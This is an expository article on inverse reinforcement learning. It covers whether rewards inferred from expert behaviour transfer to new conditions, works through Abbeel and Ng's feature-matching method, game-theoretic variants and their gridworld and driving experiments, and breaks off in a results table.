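# Does a reward function inferred from behaviour carry over to new conditions? The evidence from gridworld and driving experiments

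## Rewards, policies and what counts as a new situation

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring, from a record of behaviour, a reward function that would explain it. A reward function assigns a number to each situation, or to each action in each situation, with higher numbers for better ones. Researchers call whoever produced the behaviour "the expert", whether that is a taxi driver, a helicopter pilot or an animal, though the expert may not be perfect.

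A machine can plan with the inferred reward function even in places where nobody watched the expert, but it is much less clear whether those plans will be good. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether a reward learned from one car's demonstrations in one city could train a different car in another. The answer depends a good deal on how the cities differ and on how we score the new car's driving.

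### A drive as a decision process

Nearly all of this work describes the expert's world as a Markov decision process. For a car on a motorway, the state is everything relevant about the present moment, such as the car's lane, its speed and the positions of the cars around it. The actions are what the driver can do next, such as brake, accelerate or change lane. The dynamics are the probabilities that each action in each state leads to each next state, so braking at a given speed has different dynamics on ice and on dry tarmac. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the car got there. A start distribution gives the probability of beginning in each state. The remaining parts are the reward R and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks rewards more the later they arrive.

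A policy, written π, is a rule that gives, for each state, the action to take or the probability of each action. Its value is the discounted total of reward that it earns on average:

V(π) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ]

Here s₀ is the starting state, s₁ is the next state, and E is the average over possible starting states and the randomness in the dynamics. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds the policy with the highest value for a given reward, whereas IRL infers a reward from observed behaviour.

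The reward in that formula is state-only, meaning that it depends on the state alone. Other authors let it depend on the action too, or even on the next state. Within one environment, including the next state adds nothing, because one can replace the reward with its average over the possible next states. But *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that the averaged reward is equivalent to the original only while the dynamics stay the same as those used for the averaging.

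Real driving has far too many states for anyone to score them one by one, so most work assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, meaning measured properties of a state. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give examples for a motorway: whether the car has just hit another one, whether it is in the middle lane. The unknown part is then only the list of weights. (The expected discounted total of each feature, its "feature expectation", is then enough to fix a policy's value.)

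### Why infer a reward, and why the answer is never unique

Part of the motive was practical. Abbeel and Ng wrote that they could drive competently but did not believe they could write down the right weights for "driving well". Engineers in industry told them much the same, and tended to adjust a reward by hand until the behaviour looked right.

The other motive for inferring a reward was portability. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem formally and called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that even a small change in the noise of the dynamics can make a learned policy useless, with no simple way to repair it, whereas the reward still applies and can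 be used to plan a new policy. Economists had met the same problem decades earlier. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, cite Robert Lucas's 1976 critique of models fitted to people's past decisions. Lucas argued that when regulations change, people's decision rules change too, so the fitted pattern no longer predicts what they do.

This is an argument about the true reward, though, and IRL delivers an inferred one.

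A driver at a junction can take a motorway route with 20 stretches or a back road with 30, and in normal traffic each stretch takes one minute. The driver's true reward is −1 for every minute on the road, undiscounted, so the driver takes the motorway. An observer could explain this choice with the true reward or with −3 per minute. A reward of +10 for turning on to the motorway, and nothing for anything else, works just as well, as if the driver liked motorways. So does a reward of zero everywhere, since then no choice is worse than any other. Any constant reward makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with whatever the expert does.

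Ng and Russell worked out exactly which state-only rewards fit a given policy. Relabel the actions so that the expert's choice in every state has the name a₁, and write P₁ for the table of transition probabilities under a₁ and P for the table under some other action. The expert's policy is then optimal if and only if, in the form that The Gradient reproduces,

(P₁ − P)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

for every other action. The part (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is just the list of long-run values of the states when one follows the expert, so the condition requires that the expert's action lead, on average, to next states at least as valuable as any alternative would. Zero satisfies this. If two rewards satisfy it then so does their sum, and so does any positive multiple of either. The feasible reward set, meaning all the rewards under which the observed behaviour would be optimal, is therefore never a single point.

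Ng and Russell's remedy was to prefer rewards that separate the expert's action from the next best one by a wide margin, and among those, small and simple ones. Many other selection rules followed. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) review many of them and note that none is guaranteed to recover the true reward.

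### An expert with some randomness

Watching a perfectly optimal expert reveals only which action is best in each state. It says nothing about how much better. Much of the recent theory therefore assumes an entropy-regularised expert, who mostly picks good actions but keeps some randomness, with worse actions less likely. Entropy here measures how evenly the expert spreads probability over the actions. The expert maximises reward plus λ times entropy, summed over time, and the best policy then has a simple form:

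π(a|s) = exp( (Q(s,a) − V(s)) / λ )

Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s and behaving optimally afterwards, and V(s) is the optimal value of state s. Both include the entropy bonus. The expert gives every action some probability. A larger λ makes the action probabilities more equal, and as λ shrinks towards zero, the expert's behaviour approaches that of an ordinary optimal expert.

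At the junction the motorway is worth ten minutes more than the back road. With λ = 5 the odds are e² to 1, so the driver takes the motorway on about 88 trips in 100. The observer can now rule out a reward of zero, which would give an even split, and −3 per minute, which would give the motorway more than 99 times in 100. But ruling out −3 requires knowing λ, because −3 per minute with λ = 15 also gives 88 in 100. Behaviour determines only the ratio of the reward to λ. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this by measuring rewards in units of the expert's randomness.

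The reward of +10 for joining the motorway survives even when λ is known. It produces exactly the same odds as ten minutes saved. The size of the preference is now visible, but not whether it comes from the turn itself or from what the turn leads to, and separating these is what Cao and colleagues call the fundamental challenge of IRL. They proved how much stays open. Pick any function v that assigns a number to each state. Then there is exactly one reward that makes the observed policy optimal and gives each state s the value v(s):

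R(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the next states)

So v can be chosen freely. Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With n states and k actions there are n × k unknown rewards, and the policy supplies n × (k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n undetermined. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, run experiments in mazes with 49 cells and five actions. Such a maze has 245 unknown rewards, and perfect knowledge of an expert's policy in it would supply 196 independent numbers, leaving 49 undetermined. Changing the reward within this remaining freedom is called potential shaping, and it leaves the best policy unchanged under the given dynamics.

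Setting v to zero everywhere gives the reward λ log π(a|s), which favours whatever the expert already does. Planning with this reward under any other dynamics, at the same λ, produces the expert's original policy. The feasible set therefore always contains at least one reward that carries over to new conditions no better than a copy of the expert's behaviour.

The entropy-regularised expert is appealing partly for a mathematical reason, since entropy regularisation makes the best policy unique. Skalse and Abate also give an intuition for why it might describe people. Suppose a traveller can take a direct train route or one that is slightly faster if they catch every connection. A traveller who never misses a train would take the faster route, but one who knows they sometimes do may sensibly take the direct one. The entropy term roughly captures this, though it is still a simple formula standing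 in for human judgement.

### Four ways a situation can be new

The source environment is where the expert acted, and the target environment is where the new policy must act. They can differ in ways that are largely unrelated to each other.

The mildest change is in where trips start, while the roads and physics stay the same. Since V(π) averages over starts, a policy can score well in the source while doing badly from a start that was rare there. Replanning with a good reward fixes this, because a policy that is optimal from every state is optimal for any start distribution.

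A new situation can also be a state the expert never visited. A careful driver never spins, so the recordings contain no spins, and a policy copied from them has no example to follow when the car does spin. An inferred reward can still score the spin through the features it shares with ordinary driving, but that score may be unreliable. Villin and colleagues note that if no policy can reach a state in the source environment, even unlimited demonstrations carry no information about its reward. This matters only if the state can be reached in the target environment.

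Theorists have studied changed dynamics the most. The states and actions keep their meaning, but the same action now leads to different results. Hao and colleagues give the example of recording drivers on a closed test track and then using the inferred reward on city streets. They also let the discount factor and the amount of randomness change. In the junction example, roadworks would change the dynamics. If a car now clears each motorway stretch with probability 0.4 per minute, the motorway takes 50 minutes on average instead of 20.

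Finally, the target may have properties that were absent from the demonstrations. For example, every recording may come from dry weather while the target has snow, or the target may have trams while the source had none. This differs from an unvisited state, where familiar features appear in an unfamiliar combination. The inferred reward may have no feature for something that matters in the target, or may have one whose weight the data never constrained, and better planning cannot correct either problem. Hao and colleagues assume that both environments share a state space and a true reward, as do Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, so their guarantees do not cover this case. A real move to another city would usually involve all four changes at once.

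### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

How wrong is an inferred reward? One could measure its distance from the true reward, entry by entry. Or one could measure regret, which is how much true reward a policy loses against the best policy in the same environment:

regret = (true value of the best policy) − (true value of the policy in use)

The best policy depends on the dynamics, so regret in the source and regret in the target are different quantities. At the junction, the three measures can give very different results. The distances below are Euclidean, over the two choices at the junction and the 50 stretches of road.

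| Inferred reward | Distance from true reward | Source regret (normal traffic) | Target regret (roadworks) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −3 per minute | 14.1 | 0 | 0 |
| +10 for joining the motorway | 12.2 | 0 | 20 minutes |
| Zero everywhere | 7.1 | 0 to 10 minutes, depending on how ties break | 0 to 20 minutes, depending on how ties break |

A learned reward can be far from the true reward and still be safe to re-use, while a closer one may not be. Arora and Doshi explain that rescaling a reward changes its distance from the true reward but not the best policy, while two rewards that agree almost everywhere can produce quite different behaviour because of a few entries. Counting the states in which two policies differ is no better, because one wrong action in a critical state may ruin the whole task. They conclude that one should compare the policies' values, but computing the loss in value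 requires the true reward. Experimenters know the true reward when they create the expert themselves, as in a gridworld (a toy environment of cells on a grid), but not when the expert is a human driver.

Regret is measured relative to the best policy, not the expert's, so a perfect imitation of a mediocre driver still has regret. Papers on entropy-regularised experts usually count the entropy bonus as part of the value, so regrets from different papers do not always measure the same quantity.

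Calling a policy "safe" in the target can also mean that its average regret is low or that its worst-case regret is low. A policy with no regret on 99 roads and a regret of 100 on the last has an average regret of 1 and a worst-case regret of 100. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call a reward transferable to a set of environments only if regret stays below a fixed bound in every one of them. Villin and colleagues likewise try to minimise the largest regret over the set. But within each environment, the value is still an average over journeys, and a rare crash can have little effect on that average unless the true reward penalises crashes heavily.

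### Three views

Abbeel and Ng represent the view that nobody needs to find the true reward, because a policy that accumulates the same features as the expert will do about as well under that reward, whatever it is. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour develop the view that the reward can be recovered well enough to plan again in a new environment, provided that the experts acted under sufficiently different dynamics or that the target environment is close to the source. The third view, for which Skalse and Abate supply much of the mathematics, is that no single inferred reward should be trusted in new conditions, because many rewards fit the same behaviour and every model of how people act on their preferences is partly false.

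## The view that matching the expert is enough and the true reward need not be found

Abbeel and Ng say in the abstract of their 2004 paper on inverse reinforcement learning that their method may never recover the expert's reward function. They did not think this mattered, because they could prove that their learner would do about as well as the expert anyway. The proof is short and sound, so if the approach fails in a new environment, one of the proof's assumptions must not hold there.

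### Why matching features limits the loss

Write φ(s) for the list of k features of state s, each between 0 and 1. The weighted-sum reward is then

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

Abbeel and Ng also require the absolute values of the weights to add up to at most 1, which keeps every reward between −1 and 1. Call any such weights admissible. The feature expectations of a policy π are the list

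μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ]

For the feature "in the right lane", the entry in μ is the expected discounted time in that lane. The weights are the same at every step, so they come out of the sum:

V(π) = E[ w·φ(s₀) + γ w·φ(s₁) + γ² w·φ(s₂) + … ] = w·μ(π)

Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore earn the same amount, whatever w is. Suppose now that they only nearly agree. Write μ_E for the expert's feature expectations, and let the learner's policy π come within a Euclidean distance ε of them. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the product of two lists is never larger than the product of their lengths, so

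|V(π) − V(π_E)| = |w·(μ(π) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ 1 × ε

The length ‖w‖ is at most 1 because a list's length never exceeds the sum of its absolute values. This holds for every admissible w at once, so it holds for the true one, and nobody has to know which one that is. (If the features miss part of the true reward, the extra loss grows with the size of the missing part.)

The inequality holds even if the expert performs badly. Abbeel and Ng describe an expert who is trying to maximise the reward "without necessarily succeeding", but the inequality would also hold for an expert who was not trying to maximise it.

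Matching features is also a weaker requirement than copying actions. Suppose the only feature is the distance from the left kerb, and the expert always drives in the middle lane. A learner that drives in the left lane on half its trips and in the right lane on the other half has the same feature expectation, though it never drives like the expert. It does equally well under any reward linear in that distance.

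### How the algorithm finds a matching policy

Trying every policy is impractical, because even a grid with 25 cells and four actions has 4²⁵ deterministic policies, about a million billion. But ordinary reinforcement learning can find the best policy for any one reward fairly quickly, so Abbeel and Ng run it on a series of rewards and collect the resulting policies. The max-margin form of their algorithm works as follows.

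1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin t.
3. If t is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise find the best policy for the reward w·φ, compute its feature expectations, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

Choosing the weights is the same problem as fitting a support vector machine, a standard method for separating two groups of points by the widest possible gap. Here one group contains only the expert's μ_E, and the other contains the learner's policies.

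The projection form is simpler. It keeps a single point μ̄, which stands for a mix of the policies found so far. In each round the weights are just the difference

w = μ_E − μ̄

so they reward whatever the learner has too little of and penalise whatever it has too much of. Reinforcement learning finds the best policy for that reward. The algorithm then draws a line from μ̄ to the new policy's feature expectations and moves μ̄ to the point on the line nearest to μ_E. The new policy scores at least as well on w as the expert does, so the line always heads towards μ_E and each round shortens the distance. The algorithm stops when the distance is at most ε.

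The driver at the junction, for example, takes the 20-minute motorway on 88 trips in 100 and the 30-minute back road on the rest. Suppose one feature counts minutes on the motorway and the other counts minutes on the back road, with no discounting. Always taking the motorway gives μ = (20, 0), always taking the back road gives (0, 30), and the driver's average is (17.6, 3.6). If the projection form starts from the back road, the weights are (17.6, 3.6) − (0, 30) = (17.6, −26.4), and the best policy for them is to take the motorway every time. The driver's average lies exactly on the line between (0, 30) and (20, 0), 88% of the way along, so the match is perfect after one round.

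The result is a mixture of policies, because neither "always motorway" nor "always back road" matches the expert. A mixture is usually needed. Reinforcement learning returns deterministic policies, whose feature expectations are the corners of a region. An expert's feature expectations are rarely at a corner if the expert varies or if they are estimated from a limited number of recordings. To follow the mixture, the learner draws one policy at random at the start of each trip and keeps to it throughout. The mixture's feature expectations are then the average of those of its policies, and at most k + 1 policies are always enough. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, showed how to turn any such mixture into one ordinary policy of equal value. In each state, this policy takes each action in proportion to the discounted number of times the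 mixture would take it there.

Alternatively, Abbeel and Ng let the designer choose from the whole collection of policies. When the max-margin form of the algorithm stops, for every admissible w at least one policy in the collection does as well as the expert, to within ε. Which policy that is depends on the true w, so a person has to inspect the policies and choose. Abbeel and Ng chose policies this way in their own driving tests, so the choice relied on some human knowledge of the reward.

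### How many rounds and how many demonstrations

Abbeel and Ng's first theorem states that both forms stop after at most

n = O( k / ((1−γ)²ε²) × log( k / ((1−γ)ε) ) )

rounds, where O hides a constant factor. The number of states does not appear, only the number of features. Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, noticed that the projection form is an instance of a general optimisation method that Frank and Wolfe published in 1956. This let them drop the logarithm. They also added steps that take probability away from policies that the mixture no longer needs, and with these the number of rounds grows only with log(1/ε), although the constant then depends on the shape of the region of feature expectations.

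That theorem assumes that μ_E is known exactly. In practice one averages over m recorded trajectories, and the second theorem says how many are enough. With probability at least 1 − δ the learner's policy earns no more than ε less than the expert's if

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1−γ))² × log(2k/δ)

The proof bounds the chance that the average for any one feature is far from its true value, adds these bounds over the k features, and then allows for errors in all the features at once.

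With k = 64, δ = 0.05 and ε(1−γ) = 0.1, the first factor is 2 × 64 / 0.01 = 12,800 and the logarithm of 2,560 is about 7.85, so the learner needs about 100,000 trajectories. No policy can earn more than 1/(1−γ) in total, so the tolerance ε is a tenth of the largest possible total. Halving the tolerance raises the number of trajectories to about 400,000. With 100 trajectories, the same formula gives a tolerance of about 3.2/(1−γ). No two policies can differ by more than 2/(1−γ), so any policy would meet that tolerance.

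These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, and far fewer demonstrations can be enough. In Abbeel and Ng's gridworlds, a few trajectories brought the learner close to the expert. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how many demonstrations the theorem requires in small gridworlds, measuring regret as a share of the gap between the best policy and a random one. The theorem requires 64,963 demonstrations to guarantee a regret below a half, and 1,624,056 to guarantee one below a tenth. Their own method keeps a probability distribution over rewards and reports a bound on regret that should hold with, say, 95% probability. In a 5 × 5 gridworld, that bound came close to zero after five or six demonstrations. The method needs so few because it uses what each of the expert's actions reveals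 about the reward and assumes a model of how the expert chooses actions. The 2004 theorem needs no such model, which is an advantage if the model might be wrong.

So the theorem is better read as a proof that the approach is consistent than as advice on how much data to collect.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The expectation in μ is an average over an environment's dynamics and starting states, so μ_E describes the expert only in the environment where the expert acted. The inequality does not refer to a second environment.

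If roadworks stretch the motorway trip in the junction example from 20 minutes to 50, the matched policy still takes the motorway on 88 trips in 100. Its feature expectations become (44, 3.6), and its trips average 47.6 minutes, although the back road takes only 30. Nobody has observed the expert during the roadworks, so there is no new μ_E to match, and no policy can reach the old one, (17.6, 3.6), under the new dynamics. The nearest mixture takes the back road on about half of the trips and averages 40 minutes, which is neither what a driver in a hurry would do nor what the expert did before the roadworks.

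A change in where trips start can cause a similar problem, because the learner may have matched the expert's average by doing better from some starts and worse from others.

The guarantee is also relative to the expert, so on its own it does not limit regret. At the junction, in normal traffic, a policy that matches the expert perfectly also takes the back road on 12 trips in 100, and so loses the same average of 1.2 minutes per trip. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state that the distance between feature expectations limits the loss against the best policy only if the expert is optimal. They also tighten the bound by replacing the Euclidean distance with the largest mismatch in any single feature. They can do this if the absolute weights add up to 1, because the worst case then puts all the weight on that feature.

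Even the tightened bound can mislead when the match is poor, because it guards against every admissible w equally. Brown and Niekum used it to rank three policies, given a single demonstration of 100 steps of motorway driving in which the car changed lanes at random but never hit anything or left the road.

| Policy | Collisions | Bound on loss from feature mismatch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Avoids other cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 |
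| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit other cars | 42.75 | 4.11 |

The safe policy ranked last because it kept to one lane while the demonstrator used all three. A car is in some lane at every step but collides only occasionally, so the lane features outweighed the collision feature. All three bounds are valid upper limits, but they are useless for choosing a policy. When Brown and Niekum instead weighted rewards by how well each explained the demonstration, they ranked the policies correctly.

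### The weights are a by-product

In the projection form of the algorithm, the weights w are only the mismatch that remains between the expert and the learner, and they depend on where the learner started. This is a reason not to reuse them in new conditions, even though a reward is supposed to be the part that carries over.

At the junction, starting from the back road gave weights of (17.6, −26.4), which include a bonus for every minute on the motorway. Starting from the motorway instead gives (17.6, 3.6) − (20, 0) = (−2.4, 3.6), which includes a bonus for every minute on the back road. The two sets of weights point in exactly opposite directions, yet both runs end after one round with the same perfect match. The driver's true reward is negative for minutes on either road. In the roadworks, a car that plans with the first set takes the motorway every time, for a regret of 20 minutes. A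 car that plans with the second set takes the back road, which is the right choice, but only by luck.

The expert's behaviour need not be optimal under these weights. The max-margin form only requires the expert to score higher than the policies found so far, not higher than every policy. With weights of (17.6, −26.4), always taking the motorway scores higher than the expert's mixture, so this reward is not in the feasible reward set. The weights also shrink as the match improves, because their length is the remaining distance. At the junction, one more round of the projection form gives a reward of zero.

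Zahavy and colleagues separate two problems that the title of Abbeel and Ng's 2004 paper combines. In their terms, inverse reinforcement learning finds weights under which no policy does much better than the expert, while apprenticeship learning finds a policy that does nearly as well as the expert under all admissible weights. The 2004 paper's theorems are about the policy. Abbeel and Ng printed the weights from their driving tests and thought that these generally made intuitive sense, but wrote that their theory "makes no guarantee about any set of weights w found". The theorems therefore don't justify planning with those weights in another environment, and if such planning works, they don't explain why.

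Later work on matching has mostly moved away from keeping a reward. In *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024) call the gap between the expert's and the learner's feature expectations a "witness", because it is the reward that most clearly distinguishes the two. They adjust the policy directly to close the gap, learn the features from data, and never fit a separate reward. On ten simulated control tasks, with one demonstration each and no record of the expert's actions, their method scored 16% higher on average than its competitors. The method imitates well, but it produces no estimate of the expert's reward to use in new conditions.

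This view seems largely reasonable for a learner that stays in the expert's conditions. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study a learner that faces a series of tasks for the same person. They point out that if the task and environment never change, the learner can copy one optimal demonstration and act correctly from then on. But once the learner uses the inferred reward in other tasks, they see failure to identify the true reward as a fundamental problem for safety as well as performance.

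### Planning for the worst weights

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, objected that the 2004 bound has two sides, so a learner that matches the expert does almost as well but "also almost as badly". They removed the upper limit on the learner's performance by also asking the designer whether each feature is good or bad, for example that speed is good and collisions are bad. They then write each feature so that more of it is better, and the weights become non-negative numbers that add up to 1.

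With that in place they treat the problem as a game. The learner picks a policy, possibly a mixture, and an imaginary opponent picks the weights that make the learner look worst next to the expert. The learner's best guaranteed result is the value of the game:

v* = max over policies π of the min over weights w of [ w·μ(π) − w·μ_E ]

The value v* is never negative, because the learner can always match the expert. If some policy beats the expert on every feature, v* is positive and the learner does better than the expert whatever the true weights are.

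To find such a policy, the algorithm starts with equal weights and computes the best policy for them. It then lowers the weight of each feature on which that policy beats the expert, raises the others, and repeats. After T rounds it returns an equal mixture of the T policies. The resulting guarantee, with high probability, is

V(π) ≥ V(π_E) + v* − ε

The number of rounds grows with log k rather than k log k, so going from 64 features to 128 requires about a sixth more rounds. The number of demonstrations required also falls, from about 100,000 to about 14,000 in the worked case above with 64 features, if one ignores the smaller approximation errors, though Syed and Schapire believed that their sharper bound on this number also applies to the 2004 algorithm. The bound is still very loose. When Brown and Niekum applied it to 9 × 9 gridworlds, they found that one demonstration guaranteed a loss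 of at most 142.59, in a setting where no policy could lose more than 20.

Syed and Schapire tried both algorithms in a simulated car on a three-lane motorway, with features for speed, collisions and leaving the road. One expert drove fast and did not care about collisions. Another drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-roads per second |
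| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Projection form, from the fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Game method, from the fast expert | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Projection form, from the bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Game method, from the bad expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| Game method, no expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The projection form reproduced both experts, including their faults. The game method did better each time, and the last two rows suggest why. With no expert, it maximises the worst-case value itself, and on these measures it drove exactly as it did when given the bad expert's demonstrations. So the improvement came from the signs on the features. The fast expert did have an influence, because the opponent could put all the weight on speed, which forced the learner to keep up with the expert.

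The size of the advantage depends on how much the designer already knows. At the junction, if the only feature is total minutes on the road and the designer knows that minutes are bad, the game's value is 1.2 minutes and the learner takes the motorway every time. But as Syed and colleagues note, the reward is already known when there is a single feature of known sign, so the problem is ordinary planning. If the minutes are split into motorway and back-road minutes, both known to be bad, the value falls to zero, because any change from the expert's mixture does worse on one of the two. A designer who does not know the signs can include every feature along with its negative, but Syed and Schapire show that this forces v* to zero and the method goes back to mimicking the expert.

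The guarantee also does not determine how the learner will behave. Syed and colleagues solved the same game as a single linear program, which was up to a hundred times faster and has the same guarantee. They tested both methods on simulated driving and scored the policies under 10,000 randomly chosen weightings. When the expert was fast but careless and averaged 8.25, the original game method averaged 9.83 and the linear program 8.84.

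All of this still applies only to the source environment. The game's value compares the learner's and the expert's feature expectations under the same dynamics and start distribution, and the opponent chooses the reward weights to hurt the learner rather than to estimate what the expert wanted. More recent work keeps both the framing and the restriction. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025), for instance, sets up IRL as this game, with the aim of finding a policy that performs well under any reward in the assumed class.

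The version without an expert is the exception, because it can be run anywhere the dynamics are known. In the roadworks, with motorway and back-road minutes as separate features, it would take the motorway on three trips in eight and average 37.5 minutes. This is faster than the matched policy's 47.6 minutes but 7.5 minutes slower than the back road.

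## What the 2004 gridworld and driving experiments tested

Abbeel and Ng tested their algorithm first in a gridworld and then in a driving simulator. They set the true reward in the gridworld, so they could measure how much reward the learner earned. The driving task had no specified reward, and they judged the driving mostly by watching it.

### A grid with 64 regions

The gridworld has 128 × 128 cells, or 16,384 states. The agent tries to move in one of the four compass directions, but 30% of the time it moves in a random direction instead. The discount factor is 0.99, so rewards more than a few hundred steps away hardly count. The agent is equally likely to start in any cell.

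Abbeel and Ng divided the grid into 64 square regions of 16 × 16 cells. Each region has one feature, which is 1 when the agent is inside the region and 0 otherwise, so the reward is the same in every cell of a region. To draw a reward, they gave each region a weight of zero with probability 0.9 and a random weight between 0 and 1 otherwise, then scaled the weights to add up to 1. They discarded grids with fewer than two rewarding regions, about 1 draw in 100. A typical grid therefore has about six rewarding regions and no penalties, so it has no equivalent of a crash. The expert is the optimal policy for this reward.

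In the convergence test, the learner received the expert's exact feature expectations, multiplied by 1 − γ so that each entry is a discounted share of time between 0 and 1. Over 40 runs, the max-margin and projection forms approached the expert at similar rates, with the projection form slightly ahead. The distance to the expert fell below 0.04 within 30 rounds, while the constants in the paper's proof would allow about 424,000.

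They then replaced the exact feature expectations with estimates based on between 1 and 100,000 sampled trajectories, and averaged the results over 20 grids. They measured the learner's value as a fraction of the expert's. Because the expert is optimal here, any shortfall from 1 is regret in the source environment.

The gridworld experiment included three simpler imitators for comparison. "Mimic the expert" repeats the expert's action in any cell where it has seen the expert and moves at random everywhere else. The second imitator records how often the expert took each action in each region and acts with those probabilities. The third always takes the expert's most common action in the region. The IRL learner came close to the expert's performance after only a few trajectories. "Mimic the expert" needed far more, and the two region-based imitators never reached that level.

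### Why the imitators fell behind

The mimic learns what to do in a cell only from trajectories that visit it. If the expert always walks away from a remote corner, a cell there appears in the data mostly when a trajectory starts on it, which has a 1 in 16,384 chance. After 16,384 trajectories, there is still about a 37% chance that none has started there. In *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, Neu and Szepesvári (2012) say the main problem with direct imitation is that samples are sparse in places the expert tends to avoid.

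After a few trajectories, the region-based imitators have data for almost every region, so they beat the mimic at first. But one rule for all 256 cells in a region is too coarse. To stay inside a rewarding region, the expert moves right when it is near the left edge and left when it is near the right edge. An imitator that always takes the region's most common action keeps moving in one direction until it leaves the region.

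The IRL learner also uses just 64 numbers, but they describe the reward, and planning turns them into a separate action for every cell, which is an advantage of learning a reward. However, planning needs the dynamics. Abbeel and Ng supplied those exactly, and none of the imitators used them. An imitator with the same knowledge could, for example, have planned a route from an unfamiliar cell to the nearest familiar one. Without a baseline like that, it is hard to say how much of the gap came from inferring a reward and how much from knowing the dynamics.

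The scoring also favoured the method, because the reported value is that of the best policy in the returned set, and identifying that policy requires the true reward. The mixture of policies can be found without the true reward, but the paper does not report its value.

In another version, the learner was given the regions with non-zero rewards, but not the size of the rewards, and it needed fewer trajectories. With all 64 features, the learner also has to match estimates of the time the expert spends crossing regions with no reward, and each estimate has its own sampling error. At the same tolerance, the theorem requires about 100,000 trajectories with 64 features and about 6,600 with six.

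### Smaller grids and worse features

The 2004 features could express the true reward exactly, because the same 64 regions defined both. Neu and Szepesvári tested how much this mattered. They ran the max-margin form on 10 × 10 grids with five random features and ten trajectories of 100 steps each, then distorted the features in two ways. "Mixed" features are random linear combinations of the originals, so a weighted sum of them can still express the true reward exactly. "Noisy" features are the originals with random numbers added, up to half of each feature's maximum, and in general no weighted sum of them matches the true reward exactly. The scores below are squared differences between the learner's and the expert's action probabilities, weighted by how often the expert visits each state.

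| Features | Max-margin form | Neu and Szepesvári's natural-gradient method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.047 | 0.005 |
| Mixed | 0.070 | 0.000 |
| Noisy | 0.247 | 0.016 |

Mixing the features can do harm even when the mixed features can still express the true reward, because the algorithm stops when a distance is small, and that distance depends on the units. At the junction, suppose someone records back-road time in hours. A mismatch of three minutes becomes 0.05, which a learner with a tolerance of 0.1 doesn't correct. The guarantee doesn't prevent this, because the proof only covers weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1, and the driver's weight of −1 per minute becomes −60 per hour.

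The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older method. Neu and Szepesvári's method directly minimises the error reported in the table, while the max-margin form is designed only to achieve equal value, which it may do with different actions. But they reported the best policy that the max-margin form found in 100 rounds, which favours that form. They also found that the projection form was less reliable and needed more data, although it had converged slightly faster in 2004. Their results suggest that the original gridworld was an easy case.

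### Two minutes at the wheel

In the driving simulator, the car travels at a constant 25 metres per second on a three-lane road, faster than all the other traffic. Its five actions are steering into each of the three lanes and driving along the left or right verge. Since the car can't brake, driving on the verge is sometimes the only way to avoid a collision.

Of the 15 features, five record which lane or verge the car is in. The other ten record the distance to the closest car in the same lane, rounded to a whole number of car lengths between −7 and +2. A distance of zero means a collision.

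One of the two authors drove for two minutes in each of five styles. Sampling ten times per second gave 1,200 samples per style, from about 3 km of road. The "nice" driver puts avoiding collisions first, then prefers the right lane to the middle, the middle to the left, and any lane to the verge. The "nasty" driver hits as many cars as possible. "Right lane nice" keeps to the right lane but leaves the road to avoid cars, while "right lane nasty" drives on the right verge and returns to the road to hit cars. The last driver stays in the middle lane and ignores other cars.

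For each style, Abbeel and Ng ran the algorithm for 30 rounds, planning on a simplified version of the simulator with discrete states, and then picked one policy by inspection. They reported that it could "qualitatively" mimic every style. They also listed the feature expectations for collisions and the five lane positions, and the weights that produced each chosen policy. The expert's values are shares of the 1,200 samples.

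| Style | Collisions, expert | Collisions, learner | Largest gap in lane use | Weight on collisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nice | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.04 (left lane) | −0.0767 |
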